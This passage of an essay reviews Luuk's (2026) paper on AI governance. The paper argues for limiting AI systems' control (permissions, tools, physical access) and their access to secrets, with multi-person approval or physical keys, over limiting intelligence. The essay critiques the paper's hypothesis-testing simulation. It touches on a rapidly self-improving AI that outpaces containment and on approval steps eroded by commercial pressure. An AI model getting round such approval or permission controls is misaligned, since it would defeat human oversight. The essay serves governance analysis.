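Because computing power is an imperfect measure, some researchers would impose limits elsewhere. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that to cause a catastrophe, an AI needs actionable knowledge and control as well as intelligence. Control here means the set of actions that the AI's permissions, tools and physical access allow. Luuk would therefore keep AI systems away from critical secrets, give them only the permissions each task needs,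 and require either approval from several people or a physical key for dangerous actions.

He supports this with a simulation in which an agent tests hypotheses to gain new abilities. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, the chance that it picks a useful one is

π = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose a tenth of the hypotheses are useful. An agent with β = 0.9 then picks a useful one 91% of the time, and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first agent is about 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it.

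Intelligence does not shorten the tests themselves. An agent that always chose perfectly finished in an average of 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, as it might in software, and 902 units when each test took 100, as in a laboratory.

Luuk then added steps that require authorisation. In the software setting, this reduced the advantage of the β = 0.9 agent over the β = 0.1 agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Suppose one agent needs one day for a task and another needs nine, and both must then wait ten days for approval. The totals become 11 and 19 days, so the first agent is less than twice as fast as the second, down from nine times. Amodei's waiting period would have a similar effect on a fast series of models.

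The ceiling on the speed-up follows largely from how Luuk set up the model. Because β cannot exceed 1, no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1. The value 0.1 is assumed rather than measured from human researchers. Each agent also keeps the same β throughout, so the simulation contains no self-improvement. Luuk presents it as an illustration of his argument, not a model of real AI systems.

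He also considers whether it would be better to limit intelligence. In his simulation, lowering β substantially delayed progress in every setting. But if an AI improves quickly, he argues, nobody can reduce its intelligence faster than it grows, so people must contain it in advance. If it improves slowly, there is also time for limits on control and knowledge to work. A less intelligent system is also less useful, so companies will resist such limits, and it can still do harm if someone gives it dangerous instructions and the means to carry them out.

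This is a good argument against trying to make a running system less intelligent, but it is weaker against a cap on chips, which governments can impose in advance. Access to a large cluster is also a form of control by Luuk's own definition. Requiring approval from two organisations and a physical key to launch a training run would be both one of his authorisation steps and a limit on computing power.

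AI research is also where his proposal offers the least protection. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception because its experiments can run at the speed of the computer, and most work on AI software is purely digital. He proposes putting "physics in the loop" by making important digital actions wait for something physical, such as a person turning a key. That would have to happen inside the AI companies, and Luuk himself expects commercial pressure to erode any approval step that causes delay.
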